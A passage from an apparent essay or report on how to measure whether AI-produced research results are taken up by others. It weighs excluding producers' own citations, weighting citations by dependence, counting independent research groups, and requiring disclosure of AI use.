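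As AI reduces the effort people put into follow-up work, that work also becomes weaker evidence that they valued the earlier result. Pohoata's paper on the minimal distance problem relied on an idea from GPT-5.6 Pro, but the original plan was Pohoata's own, so it seems reasonable to count the paper as human uptake. This would be much less reasonable if an AI system had chosen the earlier result, extended it and written the paper, and a person had only agreed to submit it.

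### Excluding the producer's own citations

The simplest remedy is to ignore citations from whoever produced the result, which a database can do easily by matching names and institutions. This would exclude the citations among OpenAI's October papers. It would also reduce a citation ring's count to zero if the rule treated the whole ring as one producer.

Deciding who counts as part of the producer is difficult. OpenAI's employees clearly do, but it is less clear whether the rule should cover mathematicians whom the company asked to check a proof or whose workshops it funds. If it covered everyone who wrote the digest of the unit distance proof, it would remove two of the four follow-up papers described earlier, including the sum-product paper. A rule that broad excludes work by the best-informed readers, though a narrower one would let through some citations that aren't independent. Reporting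 the count under both rules would take little extra work and show how much the choice affects the result. Neither rule removes citations that people unconnected to the producer make because of publicity.

### Weighting citations by dependence

A citation could count for more when the later paper needs the earlier result. Bought citations and passing mentions would then lose most of their value, and it would matter less whether a person or a model had added an unnecessary reference.

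If an expert needs half an hour to judge whether one citing paper depends on a result, checking 1,000 citations would take 500 hours. A random sample of 50 would take 25 hours, and if a fifth of the papers depended on the result, the sample would estimate that share to within about 11 percentage points. A prize committee could do this, but it would take too long to do for every paper in a large release. Software could do the first pass, but it makes mistakes, and authors could learn to write sentences that it classifies as dependence.

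Weighting also rewards the papers in Degen's case, because many of them probably did need the method. An assessor would have to judge whether the later paper was itself worth anything, which brings back much of the work that measuring uptake was supposed to save. *More science friction for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025) outlines steps that journals, reviewers and readers can take to recognise formulaic papers, but these also take up the time of people who already have too much to read.

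### Counting independent groups

Evaluators could also count how many separate research groups use a result instead of how many papers cite it. A group that publishes 20 papers with the same method would count once. This limits the reward for repetition and makes manipulation harder, because a cheat has to invent or recruit new groups.

Databases would need to identify authors reliably. Ai2 acknowledges that its Asta data identify authors only by name, so two people with the same name can appear to be one. Someone would also have to decide whether former students, regular co-authors and colleagues in the same department count as independent, and a strict rule might exclude everyone in a small branch of mathematics.

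Different names don't guarantee independent judgement either. If the errors in *n* judgements have an average correlation of ρ with one another, together they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judgements. With ρ = 0.1, a hundred citing groups are worth about nine. The preferences of the eleven models had an average correlation of 0.65, so if what they share is a bias and not an insight, all eleven are worth only about one and a half. Groups that use the same model to search the literature, or the same program to write papers, may count as separate in a database and still add very little information.

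### Disclosing AI use

Journals could require authors to state how they used AI. This would take only a few minutes, but the usual general statement would help only a little. Readers can't tell from "We used AI to improve the writing" whether AI also chose the references. Authors who fear that readers will think less of their paper have a reason not to disclose that they used AI, and journals can't easily check whether they did.

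A more useful disclosure would identify the references on which the paper's main result depends and say whether the authors had read them. This would take longer, particularly for a paper with hundreds of references, but authors could limit it to the five or ten most important. They could still lie, though a false statement about a named source is easier to challenge than a vague statement about AI. Requiring authors to share their analysis code would also help, since it would have shown Degen's team which papers came from the same software. This would be harder for authors who use private data or commercial programs.

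AI companies could publish separate counts of the papers their systems cite, as Ai2 does for Asta using detailed data from users who agree to share it. These counts would measure machine uptake, but they wouldn't show which of the suggested papers human authors later cited. Atmakuri and colleagues warn that Goodhart's law would apply to these counts too if researchers began writing papers to attract citations from AI systems.
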